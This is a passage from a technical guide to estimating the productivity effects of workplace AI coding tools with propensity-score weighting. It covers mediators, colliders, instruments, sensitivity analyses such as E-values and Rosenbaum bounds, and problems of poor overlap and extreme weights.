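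In a very small study, even a real confounder may not be worth including. In a second simulation, Brookhart and colleagues varied the strength of a single confounder. In samples of 500, adjusting for a confounder that strongly affected treatment but only weakly affected the outcome could increase the total error, because the loss of precision exceeded the reduction in bias. This happened much less often in samples of 2,500.

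### Mediators

A mediator is a variable on the path from treatment to outcome. If a coding assistant changes how many hours people spend writing code, and those hours affect how much they merge, coding hours are a mediator. Adjusting for them removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

Suppose a lottery gives some developers a tool that saves them from searching through documentation. They code for 20 hours a week instead of 15 and merge 4 changes instead of 3. The tool's effect is one extra change a week. But both groups merge one change for every five hours of coding, so comparing developers who code the same number of hours would show no effect.

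The error can also go the other way. If the tool lets developers merge the same 4 changes in 15 hours instead of 20, and meetings fill the 5 hours saved, the tool has no effect on output. But a comparison at equal hours makes its users appear to merge a third more. Neither error comes from confounding, since a lottery decided who had the tool.

In their study at Microsoft, Heilman and colleagues adjusted for coding hours to account for busy weeks, but they recognised that Copilot might also change those hours. They therefore describe their result as an efficiency effect, the difference in completed pull requests at a given level of coding and browser time. They argue that it is a lower bound on the total effect if developers don't systematically spend the time they save on other kinds of work.

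When a covariate could be a confounder, a mediator or both, the best solution is usually to measure it earlier. VanderWeele gives the example of body weight in a study of exercise and heart disease. Heavy people may find it harder to exercise, and exercise may reduce weight, so weight recorded at the same time as exercise could play either role. Weight recorded a year earlier is much more likely to be only a confounder. A study of an AI tool can likewise adjust for coding hours in the weeks before the tool arrived, but this does not account for a deadline that arises later and affects both tool use and output.

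### Colliders and the dispute over M-bias

A collider can create an association between two unrelated variables. Suppose a company surveys 400 developers about their tools. Half are interested in new tools, and half have few meetings. The two traits are unrelated, so there are 100 developers with each combination. Everyone answers the survey except the 100 who are uninterested and have many meetings.

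Suppose all developers who are interested in an AI tool use it, the others do not, and the tool has no effect. Developers with few meetings merge 5 changes a week and the rest merge 3. Across the whole company, users and non-users both average 4. Among survey respondents, users still average 4, but non-users average 5 because the only non-users who responded had few meetings. The tool therefore appears to reduce each user's output by one change a week.

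The graph for this example is tool use ← interest → survey response ← meetings → merged changes. Drawn with the causes at the top, it looks like an M, so statisticians call the error from adjusting for survey response M-bias. The survey came before anyone used the tool, so a rule to adjust for everything recorded beforehand would include survey response. VanderWeele's rule excludes it because answering a survey causes neither tool use nor output.

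The error is large here because the traits completely determine who uses the tool and who answers the survey. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated how large M-bias is in linear models. Let a and b be the strengths of the arrows from interest to tool use and to survey response, and let c and d be the strengths of the arrows from meetings to survey response and to output. All variables are on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. If the true effect is zero, adjusting for the collider gives

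bias = −abcd ÷ [1 − (ab)²]

The bias is usually tiny because it is a product of four correlations. Its size is 0.0016 if all four are 0.2, and 0.0082 if all four are 0.3. It becomes serious only when the correlations are very strong, such as 0.32 when all four are 0.7.

Ding and Miratrix also considered a variable that is both a collider and a confounder, a pattern called butterfly-bias. With every arrow in the causal diagram set to 0.2, leaving the variable out gives a bias of 0.056, while adjusting for it gives a bias of −0.0017. As they varied this shared strength, adjusting was better in about 75% of the possible range, and leaving the variable out was better only when the correlations were extremely large.

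These calculations are relevant to a dispute between Pearl and the statistician Donald Rubin. Rubin had used a study of smoking and lung cancer in which seat-belt use was one of the covariates. Pearl objected that seat-belt use could be a collider, affected both by attitudes to social norms, which also influence smoking, and by attitudes to health and safety, which also influence cancer risk. Rubin replied that M-bias is rare in practice and called refusing to adjust for some observed covariates "non-scientific ad hockery".

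Pearl is right that the bias exists, and a larger sample can't remove it. But M-bias is the only problem with adjusting for seat-belt use if the two attitudes are unrelated and health attitudes don't affect smoking, and Ding and Miratrix doubt both conditions. Income and family background probably influence both attitudes, and people who worry about their health are less likely to smoke. If the effect of health attitudes on smoking is as strong as the other effects in the graph, adjusting for seat-belt use always gives less bias than leaving it out. The formulas cover only linear models and a treatment derived from one, but they support adjusting for a covariate that could plausibly be a confounder, even if it might also be a collider.

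In studies of AI tools, colliders may do more harm when they determine who is in the sample than when they are included in the propensity score. A study that includes only people who answered a voluntary survey has already conditioned on survey response, and leaving that variable out of the score does not undo the selection.

### Instruments and bias amplification

An instrument is harmless if the other covariates remove all confounding, except that it reduces precision. If a hidden confounder remains, adjusting for an instrument usually makes the resulting bias larger. Pearl shows how this happens in a linear model with four variables, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. X is the amount of tool use, Y is output, U is a hidden confounder and Z is an instrument:

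X = c₁U + c₃Z + other causes

Y = c₀X + c₂U + other causes

The true effect is c₀. The calculation has three steps:

1. Without adjustment, the slope of Y on X is c₀ + c₁c₂, so the bias is c₁c₂.
2. Adjusting for Z removes the part of X that Z explains. The variance of X falls from 1 to 1 − c₃², but its covariance with U is still c₁, because Z and U are unrelated.
3. The bias is c₂ times that covariance divided by the remaining variance of X, which is c₁c₂ ÷ (1 − c₃²).

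The quantity c₃² is the share of the variance in tool use that the instrument explains. If an instrument explains half the variance, adjusting for it doubles the bias. With c₁ = 0.3 and c₂ = 0.4, for example, the bias rises from 0.12 to 0.24.

| Share of variance in tool use explained by the instrument | Bias after adjustment, relative to before |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times |
| 25% | 1.33 times |
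| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |

An instrument causes differences in tool use that are unrelated to a hidden confounder, as a lottery would. Adjusting for the instrument removes these useful differences, so the confounder accounts for a larger share of the differences that remain.

The same thing happens in the invented company if nobody recorded workload. Suppose a lottery invited half the developers to a demonstration of the tool. Among busy developers, 90% of those invited and 60% of the others use it. Among less busy developers, 35% of those invited and 5% of the others do. There are still 300 busy users and 120 less busy ones, so the plain gap is still 3.74. Weighting on the invitation balances it perfectly between users and non-users but raises the gap to 4.06, further from the true ATE of 1.1. The share of busy developers rises from 71% to 76% among users and falls from 17% to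 16% among non-users, so the groups become less alike in workload. The error grows by 12%, close to the 10% that Pearl's formula gives for an instrument that explains 9% of the variance in use.

Such a change in the estimate can also be a sign of hidden confounding. If the invitation really is an instrument, adding it to the score should change the estimate beyond chance only if there is hidden confounding. An unchanged estimate is less informative, because a weak instrument barely amplifies even a large bias.

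The linear formula does not always hold in nonlinear models. Pearl found some in which adjusting for an instrument reduced the bias, and others in which it created bias where there had been none. Ding and colleagues studied the case where treatment, outcome, instrument and confounder are all yes-or-no variables. They drew the ten probabilities that define such a model at random, a million times, and adjusting for the instrument gave more bias than not adjusting in 68% of the draws. That percentage may not apply to real studies, because real probabilities are not spread evenly between 0 and 1.

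Evidence from real data is limited, because the true effect is usually unknown. Ding and colleagues describe a study of small classes and children's reading scores. The estimated effect was 6.00 without the instrument in the propensity score and 2.97 with it. A separate method that uses the instrument to avoid confounding gave 8.73. If 8.73 is right, including the instrument roughly doubled the error. But the standard errors were between 1.3 and 2.0, so chance may explain part of the difference.

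Few covariates are perfect instruments. Pearl therefore also calculated how strongly Z must affect the outcome directly before adjusting for it reduces the bias. If all the effects are positive, its direct effect c₄ must be at least

c₃ × c₁c₂ ÷ (1 − c₃²)

With the same hidden confounder as before, including a covariate that explains half the variance in tool use reduces bias only if its direct effect on output is above 0.17. For a covariate with c₃ = 0.3, which explains 9% of the variance, the threshold is only 0.04. The strongest predictors of tool use are therefore the riskiest to include without good reason to think they affect output.

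An analyst can also condition on an instrument by choosing whom to study. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* (2025) examines the practice of excluding people who could not have received the treatment. For an AI tool, this might mean dropping developers without a licence. If licences have no connection with output except through tool use, having one is an instrument, and dropping unlicensed developers can amplify hidden confounding. Including the licence in the score has the same result when estimating the ATT, because unlicensed developers have a score of 0 and so a weight, e/(1 − e), of 0. Unlicensed developers may be useful controls if the company issued licences more or less at random. If it gave them to its strongest teams first, the licence is a confounder and the analyst has to adjust for it.

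### Sorting the predictors of adoption at Microsoft

The predictors of first Copilot CLI use that Murphy-Hill and colleagues found are a good test of the rule because most of them do not clearly belong to one category.

Past pull requests are the easiest covariate to classify. They belong in the propensity score, even though several other covariates predict adoption better, because they are a proxy for skill, workload and type of project, which all influence later output.

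Earlier use of Copilot in the code editor is probably a confounder, since it reflects interest in AI and may have changed how much engineers merge. Its relationship with treatment depends on how the study defines a user. Engineers who had used the editor version were more likely to try Copilot CLI, but once they tried it, they had 12% to 15% lower odds than others who tried it of using it on at least 5 of the first 14 days. A study that counts only regular users as treated therefore needs to estimate propensity scores for regular use, rather than for trying the tool.

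Colleagues' use of the tool is the strongest predictor of whether an engineer uses it, and the hardest covariate to decide on. The odds of use were also 54% higher where at least a quarter of the people with whom an engineer regularly exchanged code reviews used the tool. If engineers only copy their colleagues, colleagues' use is close to an instrument. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues could not separate influence from the tendency of similar people to work together. Engineers in the same part of the company also share products and deadlines, so colleagues' use is a proxy for unmeasured confounders. It may also affect output directly, for instance if colleagues who use the tool produce more code for the engineer to review.

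As a rough calculation, suppose half the engineers have many colleagues who use the tool, and 30% of the other half adopt it. If the first half's odds of adopting it are 216% higher, Microsoft's figure for colleagues under the same manager's manager, then 58% of them adopt it. This is only an illustration, because the Microsoft odds are for first use in a given week. Colleagues' use would then explain about 8% of the variance in adoption, and if it were a pure instrument, adjusting for it would amplify hidden bias by about 8%. With the hidden confounder from the linear example, the adjustment would be worthwhile even if colleagues' use had a direct effect on output of only 0.04. The case for including it is therefore fairly strong. Ding and colleagues recommend running the analysis with and without any covariate of uncertain status, such as this one.

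Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that adoption may be linked to the manager's own use partly because some managers tell their teams to use the tool. A manager who does this may also press the team to merge more, so the manager's own use is more likely to be a proxy for a confounder than an instrument.

The two most junior grades had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying the tool than mid-level engineers, and engineers one grade above mid-level had about 22% higher odds. Seniority also affects how much code people write, so it is a confounder. Length of service barely predicted adoption, but it is worth including if it predicts output, because that improves precision. It may also be a confounder for new employees, who tend to merge more code as they learn the job, with or without an AI tool.

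### Covariates for a study of a workplace AI tool

Every covariate needs a measurement date that applies to both users and non-users. Non-users have no first day of use, so the simplest choice is the day the tool became available to the company.

The propensity score should include past output for several separate periods. Suppose one developer merged 2, 4 and 6 changes a week in three successive months, and another merged 6, 4 and 2. Both average 4, but their output is moving in opposite directions. If developers with growing workloads are more likely to take up the tool, adjusting only for the average won't remove the difference in trend between users and non-users. Adjusting only for the latest month is not enough either, because that month may have been unusual.

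The table assumes that the outcome is the number of changes merged after the tool became available.

| Covariate | Use in the score | Reason | When to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | Include each period separately | Proxy for skill, workload and trend | At least three separate months before availability |
| Assigned work and known deadlines | Include | Confounder | Just before availability |
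| Coding hours | Include earlier hours only | Confounder beforehand, possible mediator afterwards | The months before availability |
| Seniority and role | Include | Confounder | On the day of availability |
| Length of service | Include | Improves precision; confounder for new employees | On the day of availability |
| Team and product | Include | Affects encouragement to use the tool and the type of work | On the day of availability |
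| Use of other AI tools | Include | Affects adoption and possibly output | The months before availability |
| Colleagues' and manager's attitudes to AI tools | Run with and without | Proxy for team conditions, or an instrument | Before availability, for instance from their use of earlier tools |
| Licence or early access | Include unless assigned at random | Confounder if the company chose certain teams, instrument if it drew lots | When the company decided who would have access |
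| Random invitation to a demonstration | Leave out | Instrument | Not needed for the score |
| Response to a voluntary survey | Usually leave out, and do not restrict the sample to respondents | Possible collider | Not needed for the score |
| Code reviews, hours or job satisfaction after adoption | Leave out | Possible mediators | Not needed for the score |

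## The assumption of no unmeasured confounding

The covariates for a workplace study do not include motivation, because companies rarely have a record of it. Weighting can still give the right answer if such gaps do not matter. The formal condition is

(Y(1), Y(0)) ⊥ Z | X

The assumption is that, among developers with the same recorded covariates, users and non-users would have the same distribution of output as each other if nobody had the tool, and also if everybody had it. The two groups may still differ in ways that don't affect output. Rosenbaum and Rubin call this condition, together with overlap, strong ignorability. A properly run randomised trial guarantees it, but in non-randomised studies, they write, it is "usually not known to hold".

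### Why the data cannot confirm it

In the invented company, the 300 busy users average 8 merged changes a week and the 100 busy non-users average 6. Weighting takes for granted that the users would also have averaged 6 without the tool. But every row of this table fits the company's records equally well:

| Busy users' output without the tool | Tool's effect on busy users |
|---|---|
| 6 (as weighting assumes) | 2 |
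| 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 |

The company has no data for the first column, and adding developers or improving the propensity score model would not supply any. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, make the general point that we cannot learn from data how treatment depends on an unobserved outcome.

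Repeating the analysis in different ways does not rule out unmeasured confounding. In *Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* (2026), the weighted difference in outcome between students who submitted an early assessment and those who did not was 0.386. It stayed between 0.377 and 0.391 under six changes to the analysis. As the paper acknowledges, this stability does not address confounding by motivation or preparation, since no version of the analysis included data on either.

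Medicine has a well-known case in which the assumption probably failed. A 1990 review of observational studies concluded that carotenoids in the diet reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who received beta carotene than among those who did not. Zhao and colleagues think the likeliest reason is poor control of confounding, because people who take vitamin supplements tend to be healthier and better off to begin with. (The trial tested supplements and the review concerned diet, so the treatments were not quite the same.)

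### How hidden factors bias a study of an AI tool

If an unmeasured factor makes people more likely to use the tool and also raises their output, the estimate is too high. Motivation is the obvious candidate, since a developer who wants a promotion may try every new tool and also work harder. A manager who pushes both adoption and output also biases the estimate upward.

Developers' knowledge of their upcoming work is harder to adjust for. A developer who expects to spend next month on routine tests may take up the tool because it suits that work. Routine tests probably produce more merged changes per week even without the tool, so the estimate is again too high. Adjusting for past output cannot correct this, but adjusting for a record of the work already assigned might.

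Skill at delegating is different because it may matter only once a developer has the tool. Suppose all busy developers would merge 6 changes without it. With it, the 300 users merge 2 more because they are good at describing tasks to an assistant, while the 100 non-users would merge no more. The estimated effect on busy users is correct. But weighting for the ATE applies the users' gain of 2 to the non-users as well, so the estimate for all busy developers is 2 when the true average is 1.5. If the same skill also helps developers divide work among colleagues, skilled developers merge more even without the tool, and the estimated ATT is also too high.

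Other unmeasured factors make the estimate too low. Developers who have just inherited badly documented code may turn to an assistant to explain it, and they would merge fewer changes that month with or without it.

Several of these factors probably operate at once, and they may partly cancel out. When adoption is voluntary, an overestimate seems more likely. At Microsoft, higher past output was associated with higher odds of adoption, and unrecorded factors that raise output probably also raise the odds of adoption.

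Published studies often include little discussion of confounders. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants and productivity, found 44 different confounders across 15 studies, but 21 of them came from a single paper and the median paper named one. Developer experience was the most common, appearing in six papers. The review also uses the term "confounder" loosely. It includes the accuracy of the AI's output, which is a feature of the tool and not a pre-existing difference between users and non-users.

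### The size of the bias

Suppose the invented company can use only its records, and some of its developers are ambitious. Ambition adds 2 merged changes a week, with or without the tool. In both activity groups, 60% of users and 30% of non-users are ambitious.

Among busy developers, ambition accounts for 1.2 of the users' average of 8 changes and 0.6 of the non-users' average of 6. Without ambition's contribution, the averages would be 6.8 and 5.4, so the tool's effect is 1.4, not 2. Among less busy developers, the averages would be 1.3 for users and 1.4 for non-users, so the effect is −0.1. The true ATE is therefore 0.4 × 1.4 + 0.6 × (−0.1) = 0.5. The weighted estimate is still 1.1, and it doesn't show that the tool slightly reduces output for the less busy developers, who make up 60% of the company.

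A shorter calculation gives the same answer:

bias = effect of the trait on output × gap in how common it is = 2 × 0.30 = 0.6

The gap would have to be 55 points to account for the whole estimate of 1.1. The table shows what the true effect would be, given that estimate, for other combinations.

| Gap between users and non-users | Trait adds 1 change | Trait adds 2 | Trait adds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
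| 30 points less common among users | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 points more common | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 30 points more common | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 55 points more common | 0.55 | 0 | −0.55 |

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarise this kind of formula as the confounder's "impact times its imbalance", where the imbalance is what remains after adjusting for the recorded covariates. If ambitious developers also merged more changes last year, including past output in the propensity score will shrink the 30-point gap, though probably not to zero.

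### Placebo tests and negative controls

A placebo test repeats the analysis in a setting where the true effect should be zero. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) describes the usual version, in which the researcher replaces the outcome with one the treatment cannot have affected, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. For a coding tool, this could be output from before the tool existed. A researcher can also replace the treatment, as Heilman and colleagues did at Microsoft by substituting the use of Copilot in office software.

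Suppose the company applies its weights to the changes merged in the month before the tool arrived. If ambition is a lasting trait, users come out 0.6 ahead when the difference should be zero, which reveals the confounding. If the extra output instead comes from a burst of motivation that began the week the tool arrived, the earlier month shows no difference, but the estimate is still 0.6 too high. Passing the test is evidence only against confounders that would also have affected the placebo outcome.

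A placebo estimate near zero is weak evidence against hidden confounding if it is imprecise, even for the confounders the test can detect. A 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.7 includes zero, but it also includes a bias of 0.6. The analyst must also leave the placebo outcome out of the propensity score. If the weights balance last month's output, users and non-users will match on it whether or not there is hidden confounding.

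Failing the test is a serious warning, but it does not prove that the tool has no effect. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (2022) recommends building the placebo result into the estimate. If ambition adds the same amount in both months, the company can subtract 0.6 from 1.1 and recover the true 0.5. Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between two groups, uses the same reasoning. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020) describes some newer methods that combine a placebo treatment with a placebo outcome to correct the estimate, but they require further assumptions about how the hidden confounder affects each.

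### From smoking to the E-value

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues published the first formal one in 1959, after the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested in 1958 that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. They calculated that the predisposition would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the link, which few people thought plausible.

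VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, condensed this argument into one number, the E-value. It applies to a risk ratio, the probability of the outcome among the treated divided by the probability among the controls. The strength of the hidden confounding depends on two further ratios, both measured after adjustment for the recorded covariates:

- a is the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common among the treated than among the controls.
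- b is the largest ratio by which the confounder can raise the risk of the outcome.

Such a confounder can inflate the risk ratio by at most

B = ab ÷ (a + b − 1)

B is never larger than a or b, so each must be at least as large as the observed risk ratio to explain it away. That is Cornfield's condition. The E-value is the solution when a and b are equal. Setting E² ÷ (2E − 1) equal to the risk ratio RR and solving gives

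E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse.

A weighted study of AI in mammography gives a risk ratio of 1.176 with a lower confidence limit of 1.057. The E-values are:

- Estimate: 1.176 + √(1.176 × 0.176) = 1.63
- Lower limit: 1.057 + √(1.057 × 0.057) = 1.30

A confounder that was 1.63 times as common in the AI group and multiplied the chance of the outcome by 1.63 could account for the entire estimate. If it multiplied the chance by only 1.3, it would have to be 2.85 times as common. A confounder with both ratios at 1.30 could bring the lower limit of the confidence interval down to 1.

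These are modest numbers. In one of VanderWeele and Ding's examples, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies who were exclusively breastfed, which gives an E-value of 7.2. In another, on breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia, the E-value for the confidence limit was 1.4, and VanderWeele and Ding thought a confounder that strong was not implausible. But the same E-value can mean different things in different studies. A value of 1.3 is more reassuring if the study has already adjusted for all the strong predictors of the outcome.

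### Objections to the E-value

The E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio. Two studies with the same ratio have the same E-value even if one adjusted for twenty good covariates and the other for none. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, accept that it adds no information but argue that few people can judge in their heads how much confounding a given ratio could withstand. They imagine two studies that both find a ratio of 1.18, with lower confidence limits of 1.04 and 1.12. The results look alike, but the E-values for the limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders as strong as 1.49 are much rarer.

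Other critics disagree about the direction in which E-values mislead. John Ioannidis and colleagues argued that a high E-value is falsely reassuring, because dozens of modest confounders can add up to a strong one. VanderWeele and colleagues reply that a and b already describe all the hidden confounders together, and that if several strong ones are missing, the researcher should look for better data. This reply defends the formula but doesn't help much with AI tools, because even the best available data may lack information on motivation, managers and upcoming work.

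Sander Greenland objected that a low E-value can be too pessimistic, because recorded covariates such as age often capture part of the hidden confounding. The reply to this objection is stronger, because both ratios used in the E-value refer only to the confounding left after adjustment. VanderWeele and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula assumes the least favourable distribution of the confounder, so a rare trait would bias the estimate less.

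Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, tested the E-value on records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They compared the risk of a later psychiatric diagnosis in patients who had taken certain painkillers with the risk in those who had not. They treated the risk ratio after adjustment for all 14 recorded confounders, 1.15, as the truth. Without adjustment, the risk ratio was 1.24 and the E-value was 1.79. The actual values of a and b were much larger, at 9.93 and 261, because they compare the most extreme combinations of the 14 variables. Yet this confounding raised the risk ratio by only 7%.

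An E-value is therefore the minimum strength of confounding that could explain the result, and stronger confounding may still not explain it. VanderWeele and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem by noting that adjusting for a coarser version of the confounders, with much smaller ratios, may remove nearly all the bias. But an analyst without data on the confounders cannot work out what that coarser version would be. The measure is most useful when there is one suspected confounder and earlier research gives a rough idea of its strength.

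Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, examined 87 papers that reported E-values. Only 34 named a specific unmeasured confounder, and 33 gave no E-value for the confidence interval. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, want researchers to do both, and to compare the E-value with the strength of the covariates they measured. They also point out that 52 of the 69 comparison papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

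### The partial R-squared method

Merged changes are a quantity and not a yes-or-no outcome, so explained variance is often a more natural scale than risk ratios. Cinelli and Hazlett measure a hidden confounder by two shares:

- R²_D is the share of the variance in treatment that the confounder explains, after the covariates.
- R²_Y is the share of the variance in the outcome that it explains, after the covariates and the treatment.

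In a linear regression, the bias as a fraction of the estimate is

√[R²_Y × R²_D ÷ (1 − R²_D)] ÷ f

where f² = R² ÷ (1 − R²), and R² is the share of the remaining variance in the outcome that the treatment explains. Sample size does not appear in the formula. The robustness value, RV, is the size that both shares must reach to reduce the estimate to zero:

RV = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

Suppose that, in the weighted company, tool use explains 11.5% of the variance in output that workload does not explain. Then f² is 0.13 and the robustness value is 30%. This agrees with the simpler calculation, in which a 55-point gap between the shares of users and non-users who are ambitious explains away the estimate. If 70% of users and 15% of non-users are ambitious, ambition explains 31% of the variance in tool use and 29% of the remaining variance in output. A confounder that explained all the remaining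 variance in output would need to explain only 11.5% of the variance in tool use to explain away the estimate.

The analyst can judge whether 30% is plausible by comparing the hidden confounder with a recorded covariate. An engineering manager may not know what share of variance motivation explains, but may be willing to say that it matters less than past output. Cinelli and Hazlett provide formulas that turn such a judgement into a limit on the bias.

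*Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (Wainstein and Hazlett, 2025) extends the method to weighted regressions, including those with inverse-propensity weights. Good weights leave a recorded covariate unrelated to treatment, so it would appear to have no strength when used for comparison. The paper therefore makes the comparison with "semi-weights", which deliberately leave the chosen covariate unbalanced.

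*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) uses a related method by the economist Emily Oster, which infers the possible influence of hidden factors from how much the estimate changes when the analyst adds recorded ones. The study found that Copilot increased rework on pull requests, and concluded that only an unrealistic amount of hidden selection could explain the increase. That conclusion depends on which covariates were recorded. If none of them is related to motivation, a stable estimate is no evidence about the influence of motivation.

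### Rosenbaum's bounds

Paul Rosenbaum's method applies to matched pairs of one user and one non-user with the same covariates. If there is no hidden confounding, either member of a pair was equally likely to be the user. Rosenbaum allows their odds of using the tool to differ by a factor of up to Γ (gamma), so the probability that a particular member is the user ranges from 1/(1 + Γ) to Γ/(1 + Γ). The analyst then assumes the worst case, in which the hidden factor always makes the member who would have merged more anyway the more likely user, and recalculates the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the tool had no effect.

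Suppose the user merged more than the non-user in 65 of 100 pairs.

| Γ | Highest chance that the more productive member is the user | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.002 |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 0.02 |
| 1.3 | 56.5% | 0.053 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.18 |

The result loses significance at the 5% level when Γ is about 1.3. Past output changed the odds of adoption at Microsoft by a factor of 1.34, so an unmeasured confounder of similar strength could be enough to remove significance. It would also have to predict almost perfectly which developer in each pair merges more, so these bounds are cautious. Zhao and colleagues note that the method applies only to matched studies and usually has to assume that the effect is the same for everyone to give a confidence interval for the ATE.

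### Bounds for weighted estimates

The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, adapts Rosenbaum's idea to weighting. Rosenbaum compares the odds of treatment for two people with the same covariates, while Tan compares a person's odds given the covariates and a potential outcome with the odds given the covariates alone. Tan's model limits the ratio of these odds to between 1/Λ and Λ (lambda), where a Λ of 1 means there is no unmeasured confounding. Two people with the same covariates can each be within a factor of Λ of the odds given the covariates alone and still differ from each other by a factor of Λ², so the same bound allows different amounts of confounding in the two models.

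A limit on the odds also limits the weights. A less busy developer has a score of 0.2, or odds of 0.25, so a less busy user has a weight of 5. If Λ is 1.5, the true odds could be from 0.167 to 0.375, so the weight could be from 3.67 to 7. Zhao and colleagues search these ranges for the lowest and highest possible estimates. To make mean output with the tool as high as possible, for instance, they give the most productive users their largest permitted weights and the other users their smallest. They repeat the search on bootstrap samples to allow for chance.

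Suppose half the busy developers in each of the company's groups merge 2 more changes than their group's average and half merge 2 fewer. Suppose also that half the less busy developers merge 1 more than their group's average and half merge 1 fewer. With Λ at 1.5, the estimate of 1.1 becomes a range from 0.19 to 2.03.

This range is wider than it needs to be. At one extreme, the weights count the 300 busy users as 450 people and the 120 less busy ones as 440, although the company has 400 busy developers and 600 others. No hidden confounder could produce those totals, because the company knows its developers' workloads. Dorn and Guo, in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021), rule out such weights by requiring them to balance a prediction of the outcome from the covariates. This requirement narrows the company's range to between 0.63 and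 1.57, and the range then reaches zero only when Λ is about 4.7.

The analyst can judge such a figure by leaving out a recorded covariate and seeing how much the odds of using the tool change. Without workload, every developer in the company would have a propensity score of 0.42, which is odds of 0.72. The busy developers' true odds are 3, or 4.1 times as high. A hidden factor would therefore have to be more closely tied to tool use than workload is, and workload has an unrealistically strong influence in this company. With a Λ of 1.34, the range is 0.74 to 1.46. Sampling error, which these figures leave out, would widen every range.

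A single Λ has to hold for everyone, including a developer whose manager made the tool compulsory. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) relaxes this requirement by limiting the quantiles of confounding strength, so that a small share of people can exceed the main limit, and applies this to overlap weights. Another model, which *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) relates to Tan's, limits the proportion of people whose treatment is confounded but not the strength of the confounding. For treatments that people can start and stop, *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) sets a separate Λ for each period. That would suit an AI tool, because a developer's reasons for trying it in the first month may differ from their reasons for still using it in the second.

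## Poor overlap, extreme weights and wrong models

A company that has recorded every confounder can still get a poor estimate, because weighting also needs overlap, meaning comparable people who made the opposite choice. Estimates get worse well before a propensity score reaches 0 or 1, and as scores approach those limits, small errors in the score model distort the estimates much more.

### Groups with nobody to compare

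If a client's contract forbids AI assistants, the developers working for that client have a true propensity score of 0. If a team's build process runs through the tool, its developers have a true score of 1. Statisticians call these structural violations of overlap, and collecting more data does not fix them. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) point out that the average effect then cannot be identified without relying to some extent on a model. The company can exclude such a team from the population it studies, or assume that the team's developers would respond to the tool as others do, but it cannot test that assumption with its records.

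Other groups lack users or non-users by chance. If each of 100 developers independently has a 98% chance of using the tool, all 100 will use it 13% of the time. A longer or larger study would eventually include some non-users. The data look the same in both situations, so the analyst has to ask how the company decided who could have the tool.

Suppose the invented company takes over a team of 100 very productive developers, who would average 9 merged changes a week without the tool and 10 with it. The ATE for all 1,100 developers is (1,000 × 1.1 + 100 × 1) ÷ 1,100 = 1.09. If everyone in the new team uses the tool, the weighted users represent all 1,100 developers, but the weighted non-users represent only the original 1,000. The weighted means are 5.18 for users and 3.6 for non-users, so the estimated effect is 1.58 instead of 1.09. The error is the same whether the team had no choice or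 all 100 chose the tool. The software may give no warning, because the team has no non-users whose weights would require dividing by zero.

### Effective sample size

Now suppose that 98 of the 100 use the tool. Each of the two non-users has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. The estimate is still right on average, but it depends heavily on these two people. The estimate is 1.09 if both merge 9 changes a week, and 1.32 if one of them merges only 4. If a less busy non-user, whose weight is 1.25, merged 5 fewer changes a week, the estimate would change by less than 0.01.

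The effective sample size measures this dependence. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

ESS = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

If all the weights are equal, the ESS is simply the number of people. For the company's non-users it is:

- Without the new team: 1,000² ÷ (100 × 4² + 480 × 1.25²) = 1,000,000 ÷ 2,350 = 426
- With the new team: 1,100² ÷ (2,350 + 2 × 50²) = 1,210,000 ÷ 7,350 = 165

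So the company has two more non-users but, after weighting, the equivalent of 261 fewer. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, use the same quantity, which comes from survey statistics, to approximate the factor by which weighting inflates the variance of the estimated effect. The factor is 1.43 without the new team and 2.49 with it. The calculation needs no outcome data but assumes that output is equally variable in every group.

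Extreme weights affect the ATT estimate even more. *Average treatment effect on the treated, under lack of positivity* (2023) notes that controls with scores near 1 can also have extreme weights for the ATT. Here the two non-users with scores of 0.98 each have a weight of 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49, and together they make up 19% of the weighted comparison group. The effective number of non-users falls from 190 to 47.

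The problem can be much worse in real data. Li and colleagues compared the health spending of 9,830 White and 1,446 Asian Americans after weighting on 31 covariates. One Asian woman with a body mass index of 55.4 had a propensity score close to 1 and received 33% of the Asian group's total weight. The group's effective sample size was therefore at most nine. Weighting also left several covariates, including body mass index, less balanced than they were before.

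### Why overlap shrinks as adoption spreads

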